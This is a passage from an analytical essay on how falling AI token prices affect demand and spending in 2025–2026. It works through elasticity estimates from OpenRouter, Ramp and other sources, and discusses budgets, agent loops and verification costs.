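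Those customers may have tested the models while they were cheap and then moved large jobs to them, in line with the slow switching that Zhang and colleagues describe. Luna's list price was still 80 percent lower than at launch, so it remained attractive after the offer. The customers may equally have had plans unrelated to the discount. Six days of data can't separate these explanations. Sol also stopped being a useful comparison on August 17, when it got its own half-price offer and its use jumped too.

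### Subscribers who face no price per token

All these studies cover customers who pay by the token, not the many chatbot users who pay a flat fee or nothing. When OpenAI cut Luna's price for software developers, it left the subscription prices and usage limits of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unchanged, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*.

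Total use responds less at first when some customers have subscriptions that don't change with the token price. Suppose half of all tokens go to customers who pay by the token, with an elasticity of 0.8, and the other half to subscribers whose plans stay the same. A 1 percent price cut then raises total use by only 0.4 percent.

Subscriptions still ration use, but through limits. In March 2026, Anthropic's individual plans ran from $20 to $200 a month and differed mainly in how much computing the subscriber could use. TSE describes such plans as token budgets. A question to Opus, Anthropic's larger model, uses up the budget several times faster than one to the smaller Sonnet. A subscriber who often reaches the limit therefore has a reason to economize, much like someone who pays by the token, while one who never reaches it does not. Some plans combine a limit with charges for extra use, such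 as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which includes a monthly allowance and then charges a fixed price for each further request.

Subscribers respond to the price of their plan. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 69 paying ChatGPT users said what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent would keep their plan, 22 percent would move to a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 15 percent would stop using AI altogether.

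These answers suggest that demand for ChatGPT responds more to its price than demand for AI as a whole. ChatGPT would lose 35 percent of these customers, or 1.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in price. Market demand would fall only by the 15 percent who would give up AI, or about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent increase. The market figure is based on ten people's answers to a hypothetical question, and some of them would probably use a free chatbot instead. On the other hand, if every company raised its price together, some of those who planned to switch might give up AI too. Both figures also count people rather than tokens, and the heaviest users may be the least likely to leave.

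Lower costs can still raise subscribers' use if companies loosen the limits. Suppose a provider's cost per token halves, and the provider doubles everyone's allowance at the same monthly fee. If subscribers who regularly hit the limit account for half the tokens and double their use, while the others' use stays the same, total use rises by 50 percent. That is an elasticity of 0.58 with respect to the provider's cost. If the provider keeps the saving as profit and leaves the limits unchanged, the elasticity is zero.

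## Did spending rise as tokens got cheaper in 2025 and 2026?

Spending on tokens grew severalfold over these two years, but the timing does not fit backfire in spending well. Much of the growth came while average prices were level or rising. When prices fell steeply in the second half of 2026, leaving the average token far cheaper in November than in the spring, spending almost stopped growing.

### What the OpenRouter figures can prove

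The OpenRouter marketplace has the clearest record of tokens, prices and spending together. In November 2026 it compared the week of January 5 with the week of November 16. According to EconoTimes, customers bought 44 times as many paid tokens in the later week and spent 7.6 times as much, so the average price per paid token fell 83 percent.

The price fell to 0.17 of its old level, a 5.9-fold drop. Dividing the log of the growth in tokens by the log of the fall in price gives an apparent elasticity of log 44 ÷ log 5.9, or 2.1. If only the price had changed, this would mean that demand was very elastic and that cheaper tokens caused the whole rise in spending.

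Suppose instead that better models and new customers would have raised use 7.5-fold at unchanged prices. The price fall would then explain only the remaining 5.9-fold growth in tokens (44 ÷ 7.5), the same factor by which prices fell. The true elasticity would be 1, meaning that cheaper tokens did not raise total spending, which would have grown 7.5-fold anyway.

Every row of this table fits the OpenRouter figures equally well:

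| Growth in use at unchanged prices | True elasticity | Effect of the price fall on spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 7.5-fold rise |
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 3.7-fold rise |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 1.9-fold rise |
| 7.5-fold | 1.0 | No change |
| 12-fold | 0.7 | 38% fall |
| 18-fold | 0.5 | 58% fall |

Choosing between the rows requires an estimate of the demand shift, and OpenRouter's earlier growth gives a crude one. Dubach reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 0.5 trillion to 128 trillion tokens in 20 months, a 256-fold rise. If those months ended in mid-November 2026 and paid use grew at the same rate as total use, dividing out the 44-fold rise in 2026 leaves about sixfold growth over the previous ten months or so. The average price was roughly level for most of that time, so nearly all of that growth was a demand shift. Another sixfold shift in 2026 would put the true elasticity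 at about 1.1.

That is a guess, since demand may not have shifted equally fast in both years. Agents improved a lot in 2026, and a 12-fold shift in demand would put the elasticity at 0.7. But the figure of 2.1 assumes that use would not have grown at all without cheaper tokens, which is much harder to believe.

### Why the measured elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.2

OpenRouter also calculates an elasticity for each quarter. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to November 16. EconoTimes explains that at an elasticity of 1, lower prices leave total spending unchanged. This is true of the apparent elasticity, which is a ratio of logarithms, but not of a ratio of plain percentages. In the latest four-week comparison, for example, tokens rose 39 percent while spending stayed flat, so the average price must have fallen 28 percent. The ratio of logarithms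 is then exactly 1, while dividing 39 by 28 gives 1.4.

A drop from 5.5 to 1.2 looks like a collapse in how much buyers care about price. It can also happen when buyers don't change at all. If the price falls G-fold and demand would have grown D-fold at an unchanged price, then

apparent elasticity = true elasticity + log D ÷ log G

When the price barely moves, log G is close to zero and the last term becomes very large. Suppose the true elasticity is always 0.8 and demand grows 60 percent a quarter for reasons other than price. The apparent elasticity is then 5.3 in a quarter when the price falls 10 percent and 1.3 in a quarter when it falls 60 percent.

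Something like this probably happened in 2026. By the end of March, OpenRouter's average price had fallen only about 15 percent since the start of the year, according to the research firm YipitData. By mid-November it had fallen another fivefold, leaving it 83 percent below its level at the start of the year. The later readings are more informative because the demand shift distorts the result less when the price fall is large.

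These estimates are still uncertain because demand may have changed for reasons other than price. If demand was already growing, the latest elasticity estimate of 1 is too high. With 10 percent underlying growth over the four weeks, the true elasticity would be 0.7. But if companies were cutting back at the time, demand may have shrunk at unchanged prices, and a 10 percent drop would make the true elasticity 1.3.

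These readings also depend on how much stored text customers reuse. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's co-founder, told Phillips that average prices have fallen partly because agents reuse so much of it. Suppose a customer buys a million tokens for $1, then starts running long agent jobs and adds nine million tokens of stored text at 10 cents per million. Token use has grown 10-fold, spending has grown 1.9-fold and the average price has fallen 81 percent. The apparent elasticity is 1.4, even though no list price has changed.

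### Who is missing from each series

OpenRouter's figures exclude subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI developers, free models, resellers, and customers who connect their own accounts with a developer. The remaining buyers mostly use cheap models. Selland (2026) collected about six weeks of OpenRouter data for *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* and found that roughly 80 percent of tokens went to models with an input price below $1 per million tokens, while 3.3 percent went to models priced at $5 or more.

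Ramp's payment data cover a different group of buyers from OpenRouter's. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), reports that the businesses in Ramp's data increased their token use 85-fold and their spending 29-fold between January 2025 and November 2026. These increases give an apparent elasticity of 4.1, about twice OpenRouter's, but the period is also about twice as long, so other causes of growth had more time to build up.

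Ramp's data miss large contracts signed directly with developers and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half its revenue. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the monthly report by Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms spend a median of about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business. Ramp's totals therefore depend mostly on these heavy users' budgets, and the users are largely venture-backed firms in technology and finance.

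Google publishes the longest-running count of tokens. It processed 9.7 trillion a month across all its products in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. Dubach reports 6.7-fold growth in the second of those years, which implies about 49-fold growth in the first. Google's series has no matching figure for spending, and many of its tokens go to people who pay a flat fee or nothing, so we can't calculate an elasticity from it. Sales to software developers are a better guide to paid use, and they grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion.

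Anthropic's filing for its planned share offering covers the big contracts that Ramp misses, but only for one seller and only in dollars. Tunguz reports that revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Net revenue retention, which measures existing customers' spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier, was 900 percent. If both figures cover the same period and customers, existing customers account for about two-thirds of the revenue, and most of the growth came from businesses that were already using Anthropic's models and found many more uses for them.

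Tunguz infers an elasticity well above 1 from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after which Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 percent. Sales were therefore about 1.6 times what they would have been if growth had stayed at 48 percent. YipitData puts the price cut for that model at 67 percent. But Opus 4.5 was a new model as well as a cheaper one, and some of its customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google. The jump is good evidence that Anthropic gained from the release, but it only weakly supports a high elasticity for the whole market.

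### Published figures that don't multiply out

Tokens times average price should equal spending, but in several published sets of figures it does not. In Tunguz's headline comparison for Ramp, tokens grew 11.1-fold and spending grew 4.7-fold. Those figures imply that the price fell 58 percent, but Tunguz states 43 percent. His elasticity of 4.3 is based on the smaller price fall, and would be 2.8 with the larger one.

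Tunguz cites an outside tracker that shows spending on OpenRouter rising 21-fold while tokens grew 50-fold. OpenRouter's own analysis shows spending rising 7.6-fold while tokens grew 44-fold. Different dates may explain part of the gap. If the tracker multiplies tokens by list prices, it would also overstate spending because it would miss the discount for stored text.

Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that token volume on OpenRouter has nearly tripled since March 2026, while revenue per token has fallen about 60 percent. Together, those changes would raise OpenRouter's revenue by only about a fifth. But the same summary also reports growth of 29 percent a month for four months, which would raise revenue 2.8-fold.

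Google's numbers have also been misreported. The FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage companies' cloud bills, reports that Google processed about 1.33 quadrillion tokens a month and calls this a 130-fold rise in one year. That count is roughly 130 times the May 2024 count, but the rise took more than a year, because Google was still processing only about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025.

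Small changes in method can shift the price series too. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, dates the peak of Ramp's average price to March, at $1.15 per million tokens. Phillips, writing six weeks later, puts the peak at $1.22 in late February. Forecasters can rely on the direction of these series, but the second digit of an elasticity calculated from them is less reliable.

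### The case for backfire in spring and summer

In June 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the growth in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". His evidence, summarized by Fortune (2026), was that token prices had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. Slok attributed the growth to companies using the savings to run more agents and automate more work.

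Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* measures a blended price in dollars per million tokens, not total spending. When it doubled, buyers were paying twice as much for the average token, mostly a sign that they were moving to more expensive models. The average price therefore rose during the months that Slok offered as an example of cheap tokens raising spending.

Phillips and Salas both follow the index, but Phillips describes it as weighted by volume, while Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes an average weighted by spending. The two can differ greatly. If buyers use 90 million tokens at $1 per million and 10 million at $10 per million, the average weighted by volume is $1.90 per million and the average weighted by spending is $5.74 per million. Only the average weighted by volume gives total spending when multiplied by the number of tokens.

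Other sources support Slok's conclusion better. The FinOps Foundation reports that Anthropic added about $21 billion of annualized revenue between October 2025 and April 2026, almost all from businesses' use of tokens. It argues that growing use of the most capable models outweighs any savings from cheaper ones. Tunguz also saw companies such as Coinbase and Cursor replace expensive models with cheap open ones. In *The Substitution Wave in AI*, Tunguz (2026) argued that companies put the savings straight into buying more tokens.

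Spending clearly boomed, but average prices weren't falling much at the time. Silicon Data's index rose until late May. Ramp's average price peaked in February or March, and OpenRouter's had fallen only 15 percent by the end of March. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, written in July, estimated that effective prices had fallen only about 6 percent so far that year.

The price of a fixed capability may have been falling all along, and buyers may have used the savings to move up to better models, as a defender of the backfire reading could argue. But what companies spent on work that only the new models could do is still a demand shift.

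Divergent Compute also uses too strict a test for backfire, requiring revenue to grow more than tenfold when the price falls tenfold. Token use would have to grow more than 100-fold, which implies an elasticity above 2. But after the same price drop, revenue rises if token use grows more than tenfold.

### The case that the effect is fading

Average prices then fell quickly. By late October, Silicon Data's index was 54 percent below its May peak of $2.07, and Ramp's average price was 48 percent below its own peak.

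Spending growth slowed sharply. In August, tokens on OpenRouter rose about 47 percent while spending rose only about 7 percent, according to JPMorgan figures cited in 赵's article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *每百万Token跌破1美元！高盛：“量升价崩”动摇AI资本开支逻辑*. The apparent elasticity was 1.2, although OpenRouter was running its half-price offers on GPT-5.6 that month. On Ramp, spending was flat in August and September while token use kept growing. Kharazian told Phillips that this had never happened before.

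In October, spending on Ramp rose 1.65 percent to a new peak. Kharazian reports that the average price fell 21 percent over the latest month. If both numbers cover the same weeks, token use grew about 29 percent and the apparent elasticity was 1.07. On OpenRouter, the elasticity over the latest four weeks was 1.0. The two estimates are close even though the two groups of customers buy very different models.

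OpenRouter's price elasticity was 1.2, and the growth of spending had reached zero. In *Chart of the Day*, published on November 27, Kedrosky (2026) misreads the chart of OpenRouter's data as showing that the elasticity itself is falling "ever closer to zero".

Kedrosky's broader point, that use was no longer growing enough to offset lower prices and maintain revenue, fits the autumn data. Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, made the same argument in September. In his example, prices fall 30 percent and use grows 20 percent, so revenue shrinks. That implies an elasticity of about 0.5. The autumn figures from Ramp and OpenRouter are all higher, but the true elasticity could be that low if underlying demand was still growing fast.

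Dubach estimates an elasticity near 1 by comparing annual growth rates, but also notes that spending and tokens are concentrated in different models. In large companies, open-weight models account for 19 percent of tokens but 4 percent of spending, so their tokens cost, on average, less than a fifth as much as tokens from other models. Cheap models can therefore add many tokens while hardly affecting revenue, and a new expensive model can raise revenue without adding many tokens.

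Three months of flat or slow spending is also a short record. An earlier essay from the investment firm a16z, *Jevons or Bust*, pointed out that token use on OpenRouter had levelled off in April, June and August of one year and then reached a new high each time, the last time almost entirely because of a single release by the AI company xAI. a16z stood to profit from continued growth, and those pauses were in token use rather than spending, but one popular release could end this pause too.

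### How fixed budgets push the elasticity towards 1

Dubach gives the example of a bank whose head of operations has $2 million approved for reviewing contracts with AI. The vendor then cuts its token prices tenfold. Nobody wants to ask the finance chief for a bigger budget on the grounds that the product got cheaper, so the bank spends the same $2 million and buys ten times as many tokens, enough to review ten times as many contracts. Its price elasticity of demand is therefore exactly 1.

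A binding cap has this effect whatever the user would prefer. Suppose an engineer would like to use $3,000 of tokens a month but has a limit of $1,500, and the price halves. The engineer would now like to spend about $4,240 with an elasticity of 1.5, or about $2,270 with an elasticity of 0.6. Both amounts are above the limit, so in either case the engineer spends $1,500 and gets twice as many tokens as before. Someone looking only at the bills would measure an elasticity of 1 in both cases and couldn't tell which elasticity the engineer actually has.

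Many companies found in 2026 that they needed such limits. According to Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics*, a consultancy's blog post, Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging heavy use. From June it capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding agent. In *Token烧不动了？*, also on Wallstreetcn, 叶 repeats an AI consultant's account of a client that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on its staff.

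Some of the spending had also been pointless. In the spring, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer earning $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens, and some companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Amazon found that staff were giving AI meaningless tasks to climb its leaderboard. Amazon and Meta closed their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. By September, Roytburg reports, companies were setting mid-priced models as the default, and the most capable models' share of use on Ramp had dropped from 53 to 45 percent in about a month.

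Introducing a cap or closing a leaderboard cuts use at any given price, which makes the apparent elasticity too low. Afterwards, each firm at its cap responds to further price cuts with an elasticity of 1. The heaviest users have the largest effect on total spending. In August the top 1 percent of firms on Ramp cut spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. If they account for 80 percent of the total and their staff numbers didn't change, that alone would lower total spending by nearly 8 percent.

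Buyers who switch to cheaper models lower the average price they pay, even if no seller changes a price. If a firm moves all its work from a $3 model to a $1 model and uses the same number of tokens, its spending and average price both fall by two-thirds, and the elasticity of its demand appears to be zero. The slowdown of autumn 2026 reflects both this switching and real price cuts, so it doesn't prove that demand is inelastic.

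Budgets stay fixed for a quarter or a year, and then managers set new ones. If cheaper contract review has proved useful, the bank may approve $5 million next time. If the lower price caused that rise, it counts toward the long-run elasticity, even though it comes months after the price cut. So an elasticity near 1 in the autumn of 2026 is a sensible assumption for the next few months of spending but is little help in forecasting 2028.

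Dubach argues that AI companies can earn back their investment only by winning money that customers now spend on labour, and that they are trying to win that money by charging for results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she wanted to move business customers from paying for tokens to paying for completed work.

There are early signs that more departments are budgeting for AI. On Ramp, customer service and support teams made up 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. Engineering teams still made up 72 percent, though their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Kharazian expects support teams to prefer fast, cheap models, so their token use could grow a lot before it adds much to total spending.

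## How does a lower price lead to longer runs and more agents?

OpenRouter's customers bought 44 times as many tokens in mid-November 2026 as in early January, but they probably didn't have 44 times as many jobs to give a model. When tokens get cheaper, people can also let a model reason for longer on each job, run several agents at once or pay for a better model. These responses have different limits, so a forecaster should estimate each response separately.

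### Tasks times tokens per task

Total use is a product:

total tokens = number of tasks × tokens per task

Suppose a 1% fall in the token price raises the number of tasks by a% and the tokens used per task by b%. If the price falls by a factor of G, tasks grow by a factor of G^a and tokens per task by a factor of G^b, so total tokens grow by a factor of G^(a+b). The elasticity of token use is therefore a + b, provided that both a and b are measured against the price of a token rather than the price of a whole task.

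Buyers who move up to a larger model may use no more tokens than before, but each token takes more compute and costs more. The choice of model is therefore a third factor in forecasts of compute or spending. In the illustration below, every model's price falls tenfold.

| Response | Growth | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3-fold | 0.48 |
| Tokens per task | 2-fold | 0.30 |
| Total tokens | 6-fold | 0.78 |
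| Compute per token, from moving to larger models | 1.5-fold | 0.18 |
| Total compute, if no model became more efficient | 9-fold | 0.95 |

If each model's compute per token also fell to a fifth, total compute would grow 1.8-fold. A forecaster who looked only at tokens would have expected it to grow 1.2-fold.

### More tasks become worth doing

People give a task to AI when the result is worth more than it costs. The effect of a price cut therefore depends on how many tasks are worth less than the old cost but more than the new one. If a firm has 300 possible tasks a day worth over $1 each, and 100 of them are worth over $10, cutting the cost of a task from $10 to $1 triples the number it gives to AI, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.48 in the table. Firms rarely keep lists of work they have decided not to do, so the elasticity is hard to measure in advance.

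Hill gives two examples of how firms could do more checking. A firm that checks a tenth of its transactions could check them all, which would mean ten times as many tasks. It could also judge a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three, which would take almost seven times as many tokens per task if each criterion needs its own call to the model. Together, the two changes would raise token use 67-fold. Hill offers these as possibilities, and expects little growth where extra checks have little value or the firm doesn't trust the evaluator.

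Software may have more unmet demand. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives the example of programs for a single person or a temporary need, which used to cost more to write than they were worth. The paper leaves it as an open empirical question whether total demand for software will grow by more than its cost falls.

### Each task takes more tokens

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent loads its context, reasons about what to do, uses a tool, adds the result to its context and starts again. Each pass is called a turn, and in each turn the model usually has to read everything from the earlier ones.

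Tokens therefore grow faster than turns. If each turn adds c tokens, a run of n turns reads

c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 55 turns per task on a test of office work, while its successor, Opus 5, averaged 103 at maximum effort. By the formula, 1.9 times as many turns means 3.5 times as much reading. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, the total read would rise from 3.1 million to 10.7 million tokens. The bill grows less than the reading does because stored text is discounted and some agents summarize or drop old material. The average run time also grew less, from 24 to 36 minutes.

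An agent's run can use far more tokens than a single answer. GPT-5.6 Luna used at most 333 output tokens for its $0.0004 answer to a science question, whereas the GPT-6 Astra agents described earlier read an average of 12.7 million tokens per scenario. The comparison is rough because one figure counts output and the other input, but it shows how a few agents can use more tokens than many chats.

Teams of agents don't always use more tokens per task than a single agent. If each agent rereads its full history every turn, one agent working for 100 turns reads 5,050 times the text added in each turn, while four agents working for 25 turns each read a total of 1,300 times that amount. But the agents in a team also use tokens to brief one another, exchange results and resolve conflicts. He and colleagues count these "communication tokens" as a separate cost. Teams also make it easier to attempt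 more work at once, which may affect total use more than the number of tokens per task does.

### Effort settings

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 wrote about eight times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort on a test of professional work. The two settings' Elo ratings were 407 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated work would win about 91 percent of direct comparisons.

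For the newer Opus 5.5, Dubach put the gap in tokens at about tenfold. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports 260 million output tokens for its full set of tests at maximum effort, against a median of 88 million for comparable models. If the gap is tenfold, the lower figure would be 26 million. The tests cost $8,708, including about $5,200 for output, and the average task cost $5.98. Dubach's figure was about $10 per task, perhaps because it came from a different version of the tests, which Artificial Analysis revises.

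A price cut can therefore lead to a sudden jump in use. If a developer changes an application's default from low effort to maximum, each task may use eight to ten times as many tokens. The developer might instead leave the default unchanged for a year while prices fall.

New models can also shorten runs by finishing the same job with fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that the list price per token fell by only 20 percent and that the model uses fewer tokens on typical jobs. If these two changes accounted for the whole saving, the model would use 25 percent fewer tokens. But Anthropic also cut the price of reading stored text by 60 percent, so the reduction in tokens may be smaller.

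### Buyers move up to better models

How quickly buyers move to a better model depends on what they use it for. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming tokens on OpenRouter halves in about nine weeks. In role-play the halving takes seven months, and in translation there is no decline. People translating text apparently gain little from the newest model, while programmers keep finding work the old one couldn't do.

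Most of this movement is a shift in demand, since price competition explained almost none of the market share that leading models lost. But that finding is only about prices relative to rivals'. If every model became cheaper and more firms could then afford the best one, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of market shares would not isolate the effect. A forecast of compute has to include all of the move to larger models, but the elasticity should include only the part caused by lower prices.

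### Redesign and the "structural Jevons paradox"

These responses can combine when a firm rebuilds its software around cheap tokens. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) argues that falling inference prices lead firms to adopt agent designs that need more compute. It concludes that total demand for compute is "super-elastic", meaning it rises by more than prices fall, and calls this a structural Jevons paradox.

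Suppose a firm can answer a customer's query with one model call, which uses 2,000 tokens and produces an answer worth 50 cents. It could instead send an agent to investigate and fix the problem, which uses a million tokens and produces a result worth $5. At $6 per million tokens, the agent would cost $1 more than its work is worth. At $3, it would leave the firm $2 better off, compared with about 49 cents for the single call. So when the price halves, the firm switches to the agent, and its tokens per task rise 500-fold. Over this change, the price elasticity of its token use is about 9.

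Total token use can rise sharply even if only a few firms switch to agents. If 100 queries each use 2,000 tokens and one of them moves to an agent that uses about 1 million, total use rises about sixfold.

But the switch happens only once. Below $3, the firm already uses the agent and has no reason to redesign again until an even more demanding method becomes worthwhile. If many firms switch at different prices, total demand could be very elastic for several years and then much less elastic, as it was for lighting. A firm can also switch without a fall in price. If a better model raised the value of the agent's work from $5 to $7, the firm would adopt the agent at $6 per million tokens, which would be a demand shift.

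The mechanism appears in Zhang and Zhang's calibrated simulation, which shows that their argument is coherent but doesn't measure how real firms respond. They have since rewritten the paper with Qiqi Xu. The version of December 2, 2026, is the study of how fast models lose value, and its abstract and introduction don't repeat the claim of super-elastic demand. This leaves the claim without a measurement to support it, but doesn't refute it. The elasticities of 0.7 to 0.9 in the new version are for single models over weeks, which is too short a time for firms to redesign much.

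An older model sets out when demand should be elastic. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, have buyers divide a fixed amount of spending between AI and human work. Let f measure how readily buyers substitute one for the other, and let r be AI's share of the spending. With elasticity written as a positive number, their formula becomes

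e = f(1 − r) + r

This is the earlier formula for one model among its rivals, with human work as the rival and the market elasticity set to 1. If AI is a good substitute for human work, with f = 3, the elasticity is 2.8 when AI receives a tenth of the spending, 2 when it receives half and 1.2 when it receives nine-tenths. If AI mostly complements people, with f = 0.5, the elasticity is 0.55 when AI receives a tenth of the spending.

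Narayanan and Pace expect f to rise as models improve. Demand would then become elastic as AI becomes able to replace people, and its elasticity would approach 1 as AI takes over the market. They note that their model leaves out growth in the whole economy, which could keep the paradox going. They also warn that much AI work still involves people, so the cost of a task may fall less than the price of AI.

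### Extra tokens bring smaller gains

Wiesner and colleagues see no saturation point because a reasoning model can keep using compute to explore more lines of thought and correct its own mistakes. But they also say that the compute needed for these improvements grows exponentially, so each further improvement takes more compute than the last. As shown earlier, if every doubling of compute adds the same value, the elasticity is exactly 1.

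Retries can have an even lower elasticity. Suppose a task is worth $100, each attempt has an independent 25 percent chance of success, and an automatic test identifies any attempt that worked. The first attempt adds $25 of expected value, and each later one adds three-quarters as much as the one before. At $5 an attempt, it is worth running six at once, which gives an 82 percent chance of success. At 50 cents, it is worth running 14, which raises the chance to 98 percent.

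When the price falls tenfold, the buyer uses only 2.3 times as many tokens, so spending on the task drops from $30 to $7. Demand never saturates, because more attempts always help a little, but it is still inelastic, with an elasticity of tokens per task of 0.37.

Attempts by real models are less independent than this. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. If models share blind spots, a firm gains little by paying for a seventh or eighth opinion, however cheap it is.

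The Decoder reports that the testing company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 at five effort settings on a programming benchmark. The score rose from 76.7 percent at low effort to 82 percent at medium and 89.8 percent at high. The two settings above that scored about 88 percent despite costing much more. Based on these results, a programmer already working at high effort has no reason to use more tokens when the price falls.

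The same may be true of AI research. The evaluation organization METR measured how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model when given more money for inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that spending more on inference does little, for now, to speed up algorithmic progress. The large Elo gap on professional work suggests that extra tokens help more there, so the response to lower prices has to be estimated separately for each type of task.

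### What cheaper tokens can't save

Inference was only part of the cost in the earlier example of an automated check. Suppose a task costs $10, of which $2 is for inference and $8 is for human time spent specifying and checking the work. A tenfold cut in the token price lowers the inference bill to 20 cents, but the task still costs $8.20, only 18 percent less.

Even if demand for the task is elastic, token use then grows little relative to the price cut. With an elasticity of 1.5 against the cost of the whole task, a tenfold fall in the token price raises the number of tasks by 35 percent, which is an elasticity of 0.13 against the token price. A second tenfold cut would have almost no effect, because inference would already be only 2.4 percent of the task's cost.

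The result changes if tokens can replace some of the human time. A workflow with thorough automatic testing might use ten times as many tokens but need only $2 of human time. At the old token price it would have cost $22 per task, so nobody would have used it. After the price cut it would cost $4.

| Per task | Before | After, same workflow | After, redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
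| Human time | $8.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Whole cost | $10.00 | $8.20 | $4.00 |
| Tokens, as a multiple | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Number of tasks, as a multiple | 1 | 1.35 | 3.95 |
| Total tokens, as a multiple | 1 | 1.35 | 39.5 |
| Elasticity of token use | | 0.13 | 1.60 |

Buyers are equally sensitive to the cost of the task in both cases, but the cases differ in whether agents can take over the checking. This is probably the most important thing to know when forecasting long-run demand. The market elasticity is likely to stay well below 1 if people must still review every result, while the structural Jevons argument becomes plausible if automatic tests can replace human review.

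In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) model the cost of checking as growing with the number of tasks, so it doesn't disappear as agents multiply. It stays manageable if firms can reuse the same tests across many jobs, but becomes a problem if each new combination of agents needs its own. They consider the true marginal cost of an agent to be liability for its mistakes rather than compute. They raise this caution even though they have a reason to be optimistic, having founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

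Liability can cancel the savings from a redesign. Suppose a serious mistake costs $200 and occurs in 1 percent of tasks under human review. That adds $2 to the $8.20 cost of the old workflow, bringing it to $10.20. The redesigned workflow costs $4 plus the cost of its own mistakes, so it is cheaper only if serious mistakes stay below 3.1 percent of tasks. Further falls in token prices would not raise that limit by much, since tokens make up only $2 of the cost.

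Failed attempts also take up people's time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference. If a person reviews every attempt and each retry has the same odds of success, one success takes an average of 1.3 reviews for the training-run checks and four for the coding tasks. Cheaper tokens should therefore increase use first in jobs that agents already do reliably or that software can check.

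### How many agents are running, and for how long?

The most detailed figures come from inside OpenAI, where heavy agent use is already routine. According to Tunguz, OpenAI found that its median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median was over $600 and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the top researchers.

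These figures fit Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth of inference over 250 working days.

OpenAI also measures how long the agents run. In mid-August, its research staff logged about 3.1 agent-workdays for each eight-hour human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours and explains that the count includes agents started by other agents. The typical researcher had four agents running in parallel. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. These hours don't measure output, since an agent can run for an hour and fail. Converting them to compute requires a separate estimate of how much compute an agent uses per hour.

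Other departments followed more slowly. OpenAI found that between November 2025 and June 2026, median token output among active users rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. Because these figures are for the median user, they reflect heavier use per person and not just more users.

We can't estimate a price elasticity from this growth, because OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for their tokens, and they were also getting better models and learning to use them. The figures do give a rough picture of demand when individual users have little reason to economize. After eight months of steep growth, that demand had not visibly levelled off. But AI researchers at a company that makes the models may not be typical users, since they have plenty of programming to delegate and many results that software can check.

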